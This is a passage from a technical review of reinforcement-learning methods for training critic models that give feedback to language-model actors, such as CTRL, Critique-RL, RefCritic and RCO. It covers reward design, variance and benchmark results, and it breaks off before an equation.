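Reflection can make answers worse when the model gets no outside feedback. *When Hindsight is Not 20/20* (2024) tested this with models that hadn't been trained to reflect. Their results fell on HotPotQA but rose on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Reflection helped most when the first answer was likely to be wrong. Retroformer's agent retries only after known failures, so its results don't show how the critic would affect an agent that had to reflect on every answer.

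Several later systems avoid the problem by giving advice before or during the attempt. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a small model that writes advice for each input, which a frozen model reads before it answers. The reward still comes from the frozen model's output, but it is needed only during training. *AdviSD* (2026) trains an advisor that can give advice repeatedly while the actor works, or withhold it. In one recorded interaction, it gave advice after six of the actor's 13 responses. Both advisors work without being told whether an attempt has failed, but they can't review a finished attempt to find where it went wrong.

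### Does the critic need reinforcement learning?

*SAMULE* (Ge, Romeo and colleagues, 2025) argues that Retroformer's training depends on the quality of its initial reflections, and that reinforcement learning can produce a meaningless policy on complex tasks where these are rarely informative.

Their alternative is to construct good reflections first and train the critic only by imitation. A large model compares each failed attempt with a reference plan and explains what went wrong. It then looks across several attempts at the same task to list the types of error, and across different tasks to find general advice for each type. Finally, it merges all of this into one reflection per attempt. A smaller model learns to write these reflections from the failed attempts alone, so it needs no reference plan at run time.

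Ge and colleagues report that, on planning and customer-service tasks, this critic outperformed methods trained with reinforcement learning. Their critic learned from explanations written with access to a correct plan, whereas Retroformer's learned from scores, so the result may reflect that extra information more than any weakness of reinforcement learning. They also built a conversational version in which the agent predicts each user reply and reflects when the real reply is unexpected, so it can correct itself before the task has failed.

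*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) uses imitation because reinforcement learning is slow when each attempt takes minutes, as with agents that browse the web or write research reports. Given the correct answer and the actor's attempts, a teacher model writes the advice that would have helped most. A small advisor then learns to produce that advice from the input alone.

*Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) provides the best evidence that reinforcement learning itself improves reflections, because it compares a trained critic with the same model before training. The critic and the frozen actor both start as Qwen2.5-7B. The critic reads the current system prompt and three or five attempts at different tasks of one type, then writes a new system prompt for tasks the actor has not yet seen. The actor gets one attempt at each new task,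 so it doesn't need to know whether to retry, although the critic does see which past attempts succeeded.

During training, the critic writes eight candidate prompts for each batch of attempts. The actor replays the batch with each candidate, and its average success becomes that candidate's reward for GRPO. Shalev and colleagues saw that a critic could earn high rewards by memorising a good prompt for each type of task, so they tested it on types that were absent from training. In AlfWorld, for example, the critic was trained on cleaning and heating objects and tested on cooling them. They ran the same experiment in MiniHack, a collection of small grid-world games.

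| Test task | Initial prompt (%) | Untrained critic, 3 attempts (%) | Trained critic, 3 attempts (%) | Untrained critic, 5 attempts (%) | Trained critic, 5 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld: cool and place | 13.3 | 42.4 | 49.2 | 38.8 | 48.0 |
| AlfWorld: pick two | 27.7 | 34.6 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 41.2 |
| MiniHack: dark room | 35.0 | 48.4 | 51.9 | 42.8 | 48.1 |
| MiniHack: read | 29.1 | 34.7 | 38.4 | 32.2 | 40.0 |
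| MiniHack: put on | 24.8 | 26.6 | 30.0 | 22.8 | 34.1 |
| MiniHack: zap | 10.4 | 18.8 | 14.1 | 23.1 | 27.8 |

The trained critic did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons. It led by an average of 3.4 points when the critics had three attempts to read and 8.5 points when they had five. The larger lead was partly due to the untrained critic, which mostly did worse with five attempts than with three. On cooling tasks, the untrained critic had already raised success from 13.3% to 42.4%, and training added only another 7 to 9 points.

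The gains over the initial prompt are somewhat inflated, because the critic wrote ten successive prompts in each run and the table gives the best one's score on the same tasks that Shalev and colleagues used to choose it. The comparison between the two critics is fairer, because both critics had ten tries.

Training a critic in one environment only sometimes helped in another. Shalev and colleagues trained critics on MiniHack and tested them on all six AlfWorld task types. The critic trained on batches of five beat the untrained model on four types, including heating tasks, where it scored 40.6% compared with 21.9%. The critic trained on batches of three did worse than the untrained model on all six. Shalev and colleagues think the small batches gave it too little to learn from, since GRPO gets no signal when every candidate prompt fails on every task.

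### Training the actor as well

Many recent systems no longer keep the actor frozen. *Improving Retrospective Language Agents via Joint Policy Gradient Optimization* (Feng, Lan and colleagues, 2025) trains the actor and the critic together, and rates the critic the same way Retroformer does. With two Llama-7B models, first attempts earned 82.8% of the possible reward in AlfWorld, and retries raised this to 97.0%. In HotPotQA, retries raised it from 60.9% to 71.5%.

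Feng and colleagues argue that the two models help each other learn, but their results support this only weakly, because nearly all of the jointly trained actor's advantage came from being allowed to reflect and retry. An actor trained with reinforcement learning but no critic scored 80.6% in AlfWorld and 60.7% in HotPotQA on its single attempt, almost the same as the jointly trained actor's first attempts. With Llama-13B, the jointly trained actor's first attempts in HotPotQA were worse, at 58.0% compared with 61.9% for the actor trained without a critic.

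*Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a third role, a curator that turns reflections into edits of the guidance the actor reads. It scores each reflection by the reward the actor earns after such an edit. To limit computation, each training step uses eight attempts by the actor, as an ordinary GRPO step with eight attempts per task would, and adds six short outputs from the other two roles.

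*Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) trains an agent without a separate critic. The agent reviews its finished attempts, judges how much progress it had made at each step, and trains on those judgements so that it can track its progress during later tasks.

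## How can a critic learn when its reward passes through another model?

An actor can fail after reading a good critique and succeed after reading a poor one, which makes the critic's reward misleading. Suppose the actor samples its answers and passes the checker 60% of the time after critique A but only 40% after critique B. If the trainer tries each critique once, the actor may pass after both, after neither, after only A, or after only B.

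| Refinement after A | Refinement after B | Probability | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | A |
| Passes | Passes | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | Tie |
| Fails | Fails | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | Tie |
| Fails | Passes | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | B |

The trainer ranks the critiques correctly in 36% of comparisons and wrongly in 16%, and the other 48% are ties. Because correct rankings are more than twice as common as wrong ones, training favours A over many samples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that REINFORCE's gradient estimate is likewise right on average but can vary so much that practical training depends on reducing the variance.

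It is also hard to tell which part of a critique helped, because the whole critique gets one reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a robot that takes ten actions and reaches its goal. REINFORCE makes all ten actions more likely, even if one was harmful and a later one made up for it.

### Reducing the effect of luck

Let $q(c)$ be the probability that the actor's refinement passes after critique $c$. If the actor writes $m$ independent refinements and the reward is the share that pass, the variance of the reward on one attempt is

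$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\mathrm{Var}_c\big[q(c)\big]+\frac{1}{m}\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[q(c)\,(1-q(c))\big]$$

The first term comes from differences between critiques, which the critic needs to learn. The second comes from randomness in the actor's refinements. If the critic writes A and B equally often, the first term is 0.01 and the second is $0.24/m$. With one refinement per critique ($m = 1$), critique quality therefore accounts for only 4% of the variance.

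RL4F and Retroformer remove the second term by running the actor at temperature 0. But if the actor's most probable response fails after A and passes after B, the trainer ranks the two critiques wrongly every time. This is harmless if the actor also runs at temperature 0 in use, but if the actor samples its answers, the critic would learn to write the worse critique.

Another remedy is to have the actor write several refinements for each critique and average their scores. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) trained critics of mathematical solutions this way, using eight critiques per solution and eight refinements per critique. For A and B, eight refinements each would raise the rate of correct rankings from 36% to 72%, mostly by breaking ties. The trainer would still rank them wrongly 14% of the time, though usually by a small margin. *ContextPilot* (2026), which trains agents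 to edit their own working context, uses the same averaging and shows that it lowers the reward's variance without changing what the reward estimates.

If calls to the actor take most of the compute, however, it is better to spend them on new critiques. For a fixed number of refinements, a plain policy gradient is least noisy with one refinement per critique, because each extra critique averages out some randomness and provides information about a different text. Repeated refinements make more sense when critiques take a lot of compute to write. The critiques from Tang and colleagues' two critics grew during training to averages of 3,500 and 8,000 tokens.

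In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested how much the extra samples help. They used four critiques per attempt and five refinements per critique, and a judge model compared each refinement with the first attempt twice, once in each order. For 8,000 attempts, that comes to 160,000 refinements and 320,000 comparisons. Cutting this to two critiques with one refinement each, a tenth as many refinements, made the results slightly but consistently worse. Yu and colleagues still caution that even five refinements per critique may be too few for an accurate estimate.

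For the first 600 training steps, Tang and colleagues rewarded the critic only for judging correctly whether a solution was right, so the actor didn't have to generate refinements. They added the reward for successful refinements in the last 300 steps. Critique-RL also trains the critic to judge solutions before training it to give advice.

### How CTRL prepares the critic

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic of computer programs with a method they named CTRL in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. The critic starts as a copy of the frozen actor, which is the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for programming. They chose this size after preliminary tests in which untrained 7-billion-parameter critics made programs worse on average, even when the critics could see test results.

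The training problems come from TACO, a collection of 26,443 competitive programming problems with unit tests. Xie and colleagues removed malformed and duplicate problems, as well as 47 that overlapped with their benchmarks, which left 18,820. They then built the warm start from test results that the critic would later have to do without:

1. The actor writes a program, and the trainer runs it on the unit tests.
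2. A template turns the result into a hint. If every test passes, the hint recommends brief positive feedback. If every test fails, it recommends asking for a fresh start. If some tests fail, it gives an input with the expected and actual outputs. If the program crashes, it gives the error and the code that caused it.
3. The untrained model writes a critique with the hint in its prompt. The prompt forbids it to mention the hint or to give the solution directly, and the trainer discards critiques that refer to the hint anyway.
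4. The trainer removes the hint from the prompt and trains the critic to write the same critique from the problem and the program alone.

Step 4 teaches the critic to infer from the code what the tests had revealed. As in RL4F, the warm start also gives reinforcement learning more successful critiques to reinforce. If 1% of critiques lead to a correct program, a group of eight contains at least one success only 8% of the time, compared with 57% of the time if 10% do.

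Each critique has three parts: an analysis of the program, suggestions for improving it, and a final judgement of "Correct" or "Incorrect". When the actor and critic work over several rounds, they stop as soon as the judgement is "Correct".

In one sample problem, a program receives a record of whether each pair of neighbouring numbers in a circle is equal, and must decide whether such a circle can exist. The actor's program builds the circle number by number, but its last step overwrites the first number, so its final check always succeeds. The trained critic correctly placed the error where the circle closes, but did not notice the overwriting. It also suggested a sound alternative, which was to group the positions that must be equal and look for contradictions. If the actor follows that suggestion and passes, training reinforces the vague diagnosis as much as the useful suggestion.

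### Why CTRL uses GRPO

After the warm start, the actor writes four attempts at each problem. The critic writes eight critiques of each attempt, and the actor writes one refinement per critique. The reward is 1 if the refinement passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. Two passes over the data require about 1.2 million refinements. The KL penalty has a coefficient of 0.001.

Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, which trains a value network to predict from a partly written critique whether another model's program will pass. The network's predictions were unstable. They explain that a critique's usefulness depends on its accuracy, completeness and constructiveness together, which makes it hard for the network to learn which parts earned the reward. They show only one curve of the network's average prediction and don't compare the resulting critics, so their evidence doesn't show that PPO generally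 fails at this task. RL4F trained a critic successfully with PPO, but its critiques were much shorter, its rewards gave partial credit and its actor was deterministic.

GRPO avoids the unstable network, but it gives every token of a critique the same advantage, so it doesn't identify the useful parts either. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) returns to training reasoning models with a network that predicts rewards, which it calls a "critic". It estimates a separate advantage for each chunk of up to 10,000 tokens in answers of up to 50,000. This is finer than one advantage per answer, but easier to learn than one per token.

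Xie and colleagues also give a formula for why training is noisy. They write the gradient as a sum over all possible critiques and refinements, and state that its variance is proportional to the product of the two numbers of possibilities:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\nabla_\theta)\propto|\mathcal{Y}|\cdot|\mathcal{C}|$$

This is best read as a rough reminder that both models add randomness. The trainer estimates the sum from samples, so the noise depends on how much the rewards and gradients vary among likely texts. For example, if every refinement passed, a baseline of 1 would remove the noise, however many texts were possible.

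The group baseline mainly removes differences in difficulty between tasks. On an easy problem, where most critiques lead to success, one more success changes little. Xie and colleagues add that GRPO focuses training on problems where the quality of the critique matters, since a group with equal rewards gives every critique an advantage of zero. That is only partly true when the actor samples its refinements. If eight equally good critiques each lead to success half the time, their rewards will differ in 99% of groups, and GRPO will reinforce the lucky ones.

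### Results with the critic's own base model

CodeContests is a benchmark of difficult competition problems. These are the results with Qwen2.5-Coder as the actor.

| Source of feedback | Correct programs (%) | Wrong to right (points) | Right to wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempts) | 7.88 | – | – |
| Test results only | 8.97 | 2.42 | 1.33 |
| Untrained critic with test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
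| Untrained critic (self-critique) | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Critic after supervised training | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| Same critic, two rounds | 14.18 | 7.27 | 0.97 |
| Same critic, three rounds | 15.15 | 8.12 | 0.85 |
| Same critic, five rounds | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

The paper describes the last two columns as shares of the initially wrong and initially right programs, but the figures add up only if they are shares of all programs (7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76).

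After reinforcement learning, the critic did as well without test results as the untrained model did with them. Supervised training alone had brought no gain over self-critique, because the critic led the actor to fix more programs but also to break 38% of those that were already correct. Reinforcement learning cut that share to 11%. Almost two thirds of its 3.4-point gain over supervised training came from breaking fewer correct programs, and the rest came from fixing more incorrect ones.

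Tang and colleagues found the same weakness in supervised training. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, supervised training raised one critic's accuracy in judging solutions from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the actor's accuracy after refinement rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. Many critiques reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, or located the error without explaining how to fix it.

CTRL reports relative improvements of "up to 106.1%" in its abstract. That figure comes from CodeContests, where accuracy rose from 7.88% to 16.24% after five rounds. This is a gain of 8.4 percentage points, or an increase from 13 to about 27 solved problems out of 165. The gains on the other two benchmarks were much smaller.

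| Benchmark | First attempts (%) | Untrained critic, 1 round (%) | CTRL, 1 round (%) | Untrained critic, 5 rounds (%) | CTRL, 5 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.88 | 8.36 | 11.76 | 9.21 | 16.24 |
| LiveCodeBench | 30.54 | 32.14 | 33.21 | 29.64 | 33.39 |
| MBPP+ | 77.83 | 77.83 | 78.84 | 76.03 | 78.68 |

Five rounds with CTRL raised average accuracy across the three benchmarks from 38.75% to 42.77%, a relative gain of 10%. On LiveCodeBench and MBPP+, the trained critic's clearest advantage was that it did not reduce the actor's accuracy after five rounds, whereas the untrained critic reduced it on both.

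Some of the gain on CodeContests may come from trying again. Xie and colleagues compare CTRL with other critics, but not with an actor that gets only the verdict "Incorrect" and starts afresh. Refinements guided by CTRL were also less similar to the first attempts than refinements made after self-critique, with an average similarity of 0.31 compared with 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), which trains critics for agents, does compare eight retries guided by a critique with eight retries without one. The guided retries earned more reward in both of its test environments. Critiques can therefore help more than retrying alone, but how much they did so in CTRL is unknown.

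### Repeated refinement as a Markov chain

Xie and colleagues model repeated refinement as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Here the two states are a right answer and a wrong answer. Let $a$ be the probability that a right answer stays right after a round, and $b$ the probability that a wrong answer becomes right. If $A_t$ is the accuracy after $t$ rounds, then

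$$A_{t+1}=a\,A_t+b\,(1-A_t)$$

Accuracy stops changing when the two sides are equal, at

$$A^*=\frac{b}{1-a+b}$$

and the gap to this limit shrinks by a factor of $a-b$ in each round:

$$A_t=A^*+(a-b)^t\,(A_0-A^*)$$

The paper's simulations start from an accuracy of 10%. The weak critic has $a=0.7$ and $b=0.15$, so accuracy tends to $0.15/0.45$, or 33%. The strong critic has $a=0.9$ and $b=0.3$, so accuracy tends to $0.3/0.4$, or 75%. After one round, accuracy is 20.5% with the weak critic and 36% with the strong one. These figures are for the latest answer, whereas the paper's curves show the success rate after an imperfect classifier has chosen among all the attempts.

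The limit doesn't depend on the starting accuracy, so with the weak critic, an actor that starts at 90% would also fall towards 33%. If the actor never revises correct answers, $a$ is 1 and the limit is 100% for any $b$ above zero.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated the two rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results. Their models had no critic and answered the question again with only the latest answer in the prompt.

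The formula holds only if both rates stay constant from round to round and if earlier answers and critiques have no influence except through the latest answer. When some tasks are harder than others, $b$ often falls because the easier ones get repaired first. On HotPotQA, Retroformer's success rate rose from 34% to 48% after one retry, which means it repaired 21% of the failures. At that constant rate it would have reached 75% after four retries, but it reached only 54%. Retroformer also keeps old reflections in the prompt, which violates the second condition.

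CTRL's results depart from the formula in the same direction. In the first round, $a$ was 0.892 and $b$ was 0.051. The table compares the reported results with a chain that keeps these rates and with an alternative. In the alternative, 9.5% of all programs are wrong but repairable, and each has a 50% chance of being repaired per round. The other wrong programs never improve, and the loss from spoiled programs stays at 0.85 points.

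| Rounds | Reported (%) | Constant rates (%) | Two kinds of wrong program (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.76 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 14.18 | 15.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 15.15 | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| 5 | 16.24 | 22.0 | 16.2 |

With constant rates, accuracy would continue to rise towards 32%. The alternative fits far better and levels off at about 16.5%, so after five rounds this critic may be able to improve this actor's accuracy only a little more. But the alternative was fitted after the fact to four numbers, and other explanations are possible. For instance, a wrong program that the critic judges "Correct" gets no further rounds.

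Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, warns that the two rates are not fixed properties of a model. In his arithmetic experiments, rates pooled over easy and hard problems could predict poorly when the mix changed, and estimating them separately for each difficulty level reduced the error on average. The rates also depend on what the actor reads. Among 357 programs that already passed their tests, a revising model broke 28 when it worked alone and 100 when its prompt included material from a second model.

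## How should the critic's reward be defined?

A critic has to judge whether the first attempt is correct and, if it isn't, give advice that helps the actor fix it. In Critique-RL, Xi and colleagues measure these abilities separately, as discrimination (how often the critic's verdict on the first attempt is right) and helpfulness (how much the actor improves). RL4F, Retroformer and CTRL reward the critic only for what the actor does next, so a critic can earn a reward after a wrong verdict or get none after a right one.

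### Rewards for tasks with a checker

Let $k(y)$ be 1 if the checker accepts answer $y$ and 0 if it doesn't. Let $v(c)$ be the verdict stated in the critique, with 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". Xi and colleagues define four rewards:

- The refinement reward is $k(y')$, the correctness of the refinement.
- The change reward is $k(y')-k(y)$, the change in correctness from the first answer to the refinement.
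- The correction bonus is 1 if the actor turns a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 if it keeps a right answer right, and 0 if the refinement is wrong.
- The verdict reward is 1 if $v(c)=k(y)$ and 0 otherwise.

| First answer | Refinement | Refinement reward | Change reward | Correction bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
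| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The change reward and the refinement reward teach the critic the same thing if the baseline is the mean reward of several critiques of the same first answer. The change reward subtracts $k(y)$ so that the critic gets no credit for an answer that was already right. But $k(y)$ is equal for all of these critiques, so it cancels when the baseline is subtracted, as the earlier return does in Retroformer's pairs. For example, suppose the first answer is right, and the actor keeps it right after three critiques but makes it wrong after a fourth. The refinement rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75. The change rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −1, with a mean of −0.25. Either way, the first three critiques get an advantage of +0.25 and the last gets −0.75.

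The correction bonus does change the signal. In the same example, the rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, so the advantages shrink to +0.05 and −0.15. When the first answer is wrong, the bonus equals the refinement reward, so spoiling a right answer counts only a fifth as much as failing to repair a wrong one. GRPO would undo this difference because it divides each group's advantages by their standard deviation, which is also five times smaller. Critique-RL uses a related algorithm, RLOO, which compares each critique's reward with the average of the others in its group but does not divide by the standard deviation.

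The verdict reward depends only on the first answer, so the trainer can compute it without generating refinements. *Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues) uses this reward to train the model that writes the code, with no separate critic. It replaces 20% of the ordinary reinforcement learning data with critique tasks, and the resulting models write better code than models trained on ordinary data alone.

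### Conservative and aggressive critics

Xi and colleagues first tried the three rewards based on refinements on GSM8K, with Qwen2.5-3B as the base model. The refinement reward and the change reward both produced conservative critics. As training went on, the actor changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but it got little better at fixing wrong answers. The correction bonus produced an aggressive critic, which led the actor to fix more wrong answers, but no fewer right answers became wrong. With all three rewards, the critic's verdicts got better on either right or wrong first answers and worse on the other kind.

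Xi and colleagues suggest that rewards based on refinements target helpfulness and neglect discrimination. A simple calculation shows how this could make a critic conservative or aggressive. Suppose that, from everything the critic can detect, a first answer has probability $w$ of being wrong. If the critic approves, the actor leaves the answer alone. If the critic objects, the actor repairs a wrong answer with probability $g$ and spoils a right one with probability $s$. Under the refinement reward, objecting has the higher expected reward when

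$$w\,g>(1-w)\,s$$

The correction bonus multiplies the right-hand side by 0.2. If $g$ is 0.2 and $s$ is 0.4, the refinement reward favours objecting only when the answer is more than 67% likely to be wrong. With the correction bonus, this threshold falls to 29%, and with the verdict reward it is always 50%.

The 67% threshold also gives the actor its highest accuracy, so being conservative may be the best a critic can do when its judgement is poor. Changing the reward for corrections only moves the threshold. To improve results on both kinds of answer, the critic has to get better at telling them apart.

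### Training the verdict before the advice

Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages after its warm start. Stage I uses only the verdict reward, with a KL penalty that keeps the critic close to the supervised model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_{\text{dis}}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{SFT}}\,\|\,\pi_\phi)\,\big]$$

Here $r_{\text{dis}}$ is the verdict reward. In Stage II, the trainer adds the refinement reward, $r_{\text{refine}}$, and keeps the critic close to the Stage I model, $\pi_{\text{I}}$:

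$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_{\text{refine}}+\beta_1 r_{\text{dis}}-\beta_2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{I}}\,\|\,\pi_\phi)\,\big]$$

Each stage lasts 500 steps. It is unclear how heavily Stage II weights the verdict, because Xi and colleagues give $\beta_1$ as 0.2 when they describe their experiments and as 0.9 in an appendix.

The actor and critic start from the same base model. Before freezing the actor, Xi and colleagues trained it on 21,973 worked solutions and 12,000 refinements. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH (competition problems), GSM8K and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra). The CTRL-style critic is Xi and colleagues' own version of CTRL, which they trained on these tasks with GRPO and the refinement reward.

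| Critic | MATH: accuracy (%) | MATH: right verdicts (%) | GSM8K: accuracy (%) | GSM8K: right verdicts (%) | AQuA: accuracy (%) | AQuA: right verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answers) | 36.9 | – | 66.0 | – | 50.0 | – |
| Supervised | 44.2 | 66.5 | 69.1 | 76.3 | 46.5 | 62.0 |
| CTRL-style | 46.1 | 69.3 | 70.6 | 76.7 | 53.5 | 62.2 |
| Critique-RL | 48.6 | 82.8 | 75.9 | 87.4 | 56.7 | 69.9 |

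On MATH, the supervised critic accounts for 7.3 of the 11.7 points that Critique-RL gains over the first answers. Some of those 7.3 points may come from the second pass alone, because the comparison doesn't include this specially trained actor revising its answers without a critique. Reinforcement learning matters more on the other two tests. It accounts for about two thirds of the gain on GSM8K, and on AQuA it turns a loss of 3.5 points into a gain of 6.7.

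Critique-RL's critic leads the CTRL-style critic by 2.5 points on MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of problems. Critique-RL's critic trained for 1,000 steps in total, and longer training could explain part of its lead if the CTRL-style critic trained for fewer. A second round of both stages raised accuracy on MATH from 48.6% to 51.0%, so the critic was still improving when the first round ended.

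The published GSM8K result of 75.9% is probably somewhat inflated, because it is the best of seven slightly different settings that Xi and colleagues report in a test of the three coefficients. The other six average 74.5%, which is still 4 points above the CTRL-style critic.

With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, accuracy on MATH rose from 45.7% to 51.8% with the supervised critic, 53.9% with the CTRL-style critic and 58.4% with Critique-RL. On AQuA, however, Critique-RL led the CTRL-style critic by only 0.8 points, or two of the 254 questions.

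### Does the critic give better advice or only better verdicts?

To test this, Xi and colleagues supplied the true verdict at test time, so the critic only had to give useful feedback. With Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, accuracy was 48.4% with the supervised critic, 50.2% with the CTRL-style critic and 53.3% with Critique-RL. Assuming the actor revised only its wrong answers, it corrected 18%, 21% and 26% of them, respectively.

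Critique-RL's lead over the supervised critic was about as large with the true verdict on each answer (4.9 points) as without it (4.4 points), so the lead doesn't come only from leaving right answers unchanged. Being better at telling right answers from wrong ones may still contribute, because a critic that finds no error in a wrong answer can give little advice on fixing it.

Xi and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the training, again with Qwen2.5-3B.

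| Training | MATH: accuracy (%) | MATH: right verdicts (%) | AQuA: accuracy (%) | AQuA: right verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-RL | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 69.9 |
| Stage I only | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 | 68.2 |
| Stage II only | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| Stage II without the verdict reward or KL penalty | 47.3 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 61.6 |
| Stage II with the change reward | 48.2 | 82.6 | 53.9 | 68.4 |
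| Stage II with the correction bonus | 47.7 | 82.0 | 54.7 | 68.4 |

On MATH, better verdicts alone helped the actor only a little. Compared with the supervised critic, Stage I raised verdict accuracy by 12 points but the actor's accuracy by only 1.7. The CTRL-style critic, which had no verdict reward, had verdict accuracy 9 points lower than the Stage I critic's, yet the actor did equally well with both. On AQuA, Stage I alone raised the actor's accuracy by 8.2 points over the supervised critic, most of Critique-RL's 10.2-point gain. But the CTRL-style critic raised it by 7.1 points with almost no improvement in its verdicts, so better verdicts may not explain the whole gain. Combining the rewards worked best on both tests. The order seems to matter less on MATH, where training with the combined reward from the start lowered accuracy by only 1 point.

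Comparing the change reward with the refinement reward gives a rough idea of how much these results vary by chance. If the critiques in each group all followed the same first answer, the two rewards would have produced identical advantages, so any difference between the two critics would be due to chance. The critics differ by 0.4 points on MATH and 2.8 on AQuA. Most of the AQuA differences in this table are no larger than 2.8 points, so they are weak evidence for any one part of the method.

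### Rewarding advice only after a correct verdict

RefCritic, the method of Tang and colleagues, also combines the two kinds of reward, but it rewards advice only when the first answer is wrong and the critic has said so. The total is

$$r=r_{\text{dis}}+\lambda\,r_{\text{adv}}$$

where $r_{\text{adv}}$ is the share of eight refinements that are right if the critic has correctly identified a wrong answer, and 0 in every other case. With $\lambda=1$, a critic that flags a wrong answer gets a reward of 1 for its verdict, plus 0.5 if four of the eight refinements succeed. A critic that approves a right answer gets 1, and any wrong verdict gets 0 even if the actor would have succeeded anyway.

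This fits how RefCritic is used, since the actor revises only answers that the critic judges incorrect. A correct verdict therefore keeps a right answer from being revised. In Critique-RL, by contrast, the actor revises its answer after every critique.

The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct after one round of critique, with a critic trained from the same model.

| Training of the critic | AIME 2025 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | OlympiadBench (%) |
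|---|---|---|---|
| No critic (first answers) | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Supervised | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Then verdict reward | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Then more training with the verdict reward | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Or more training with both rewards | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

Verdict training added 3.5 to 4.8 points over the supervised critic, more than the 1.7 points that Stage I of Critique-RL added on MATH, possibly because about 86% of the first answers on AIME were wrong, so a correct verdict often led the actor to retry a problem it had gotten wrong.

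Comparing the last two rows is the fairest test of the reward for advice, because both critics received further training. The reward for advice added 1.6 points on AIME 2025, 1.3 on AIME 2024 and 2.1 on OlympiadBench. Without the extra verdict training as a control, it would have appeared to add 2.7 to 4.3 points. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so 1.6 points is about half a problem, and averaging over many sampled answers doesn't add problems to the test. The gains on all three tests together are more convincing than the gain on any one.

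The reward for advice barely changed accuracy when Tang and colleagues used a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for both roles. Adding it after verdict training moved accuracy from 55.1% to 56.3% on AIME 2025, from 73.5% to 72.8% on AIME 2024, and from 80.4% to 80.3% on OlympiadBench. A reasoning model that learns its answer is wrong may often be able to find the correction without much advice, or verdict training may have already taught this critic to write useful critiques. In either case, a reward for advice does not always add much to a reward for verdicts.

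### Replacing the checker with a model

A summary or a story has no single correct answer, so the trainer needs another way to score it. One option is a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a text. Xi and colleagues adapted Critique-RL to news summaries in this way. The reward model scores each summary from 1 to 10, and the critic has to predict that score as well as advise the actor. If the critic predicts $v(c)$ and the reward model gives $q(y)$, the verdict reward becomes

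$$r_{\text{dis}}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{|v(c)-q(y)|}{\delta}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the largest error that can still earn any reward. With $\delta=4$, for instance, a prediction that is 1 point off would earn 0.75.

After training, the critic's average error fell from 2.77 points to 0.98. Revision with the trained critic raised the summaries' score from 19.69 to 20.81 on the reward model's original scale, compared with 19.94 after revision with an untrained critic. But a reward model supplied both the training signal and the test scores, so the result shows only that the critic learned to raise such scores. It doesn't show whether readers would prefer the summaries.

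### Rewarding improvement over the first answer

A judge model, which compares two texts directly, avoids the need to put a number on each one. RCO, the method of Yu and colleagues, rewards a critique for how often the judge prefers the actor's refinement to its first answer. They call this critique utility, and estimate it from $M$ refinements:

$$U(c)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}p(y'_j,y)$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the judge prefers the refinement, 0.5 if it rates the two equally and 0 if it prefers the first answer. With five refinements, each compared in both orders, $U$ is the average of ten scores. If the judge preferred the refinement in seven comparisons and the first answer in two, and rated the two equally in one, $U$ would be 0.75.

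Unlike the other methods in this section, RCO doesn't use a policy gradient. Its loss starts from the same goal, a high average reward with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The critic that best meets this goal, $\pi^*$, has a known form:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)}=\frac{U(c)}{\beta}-\log Z$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and RCO estimates it as the average of $e^{U/\beta}$ over the four critiques of the same answer. The right-hand side is then a known number for each critique, so training can fit the critic to it by minimising the squared error:

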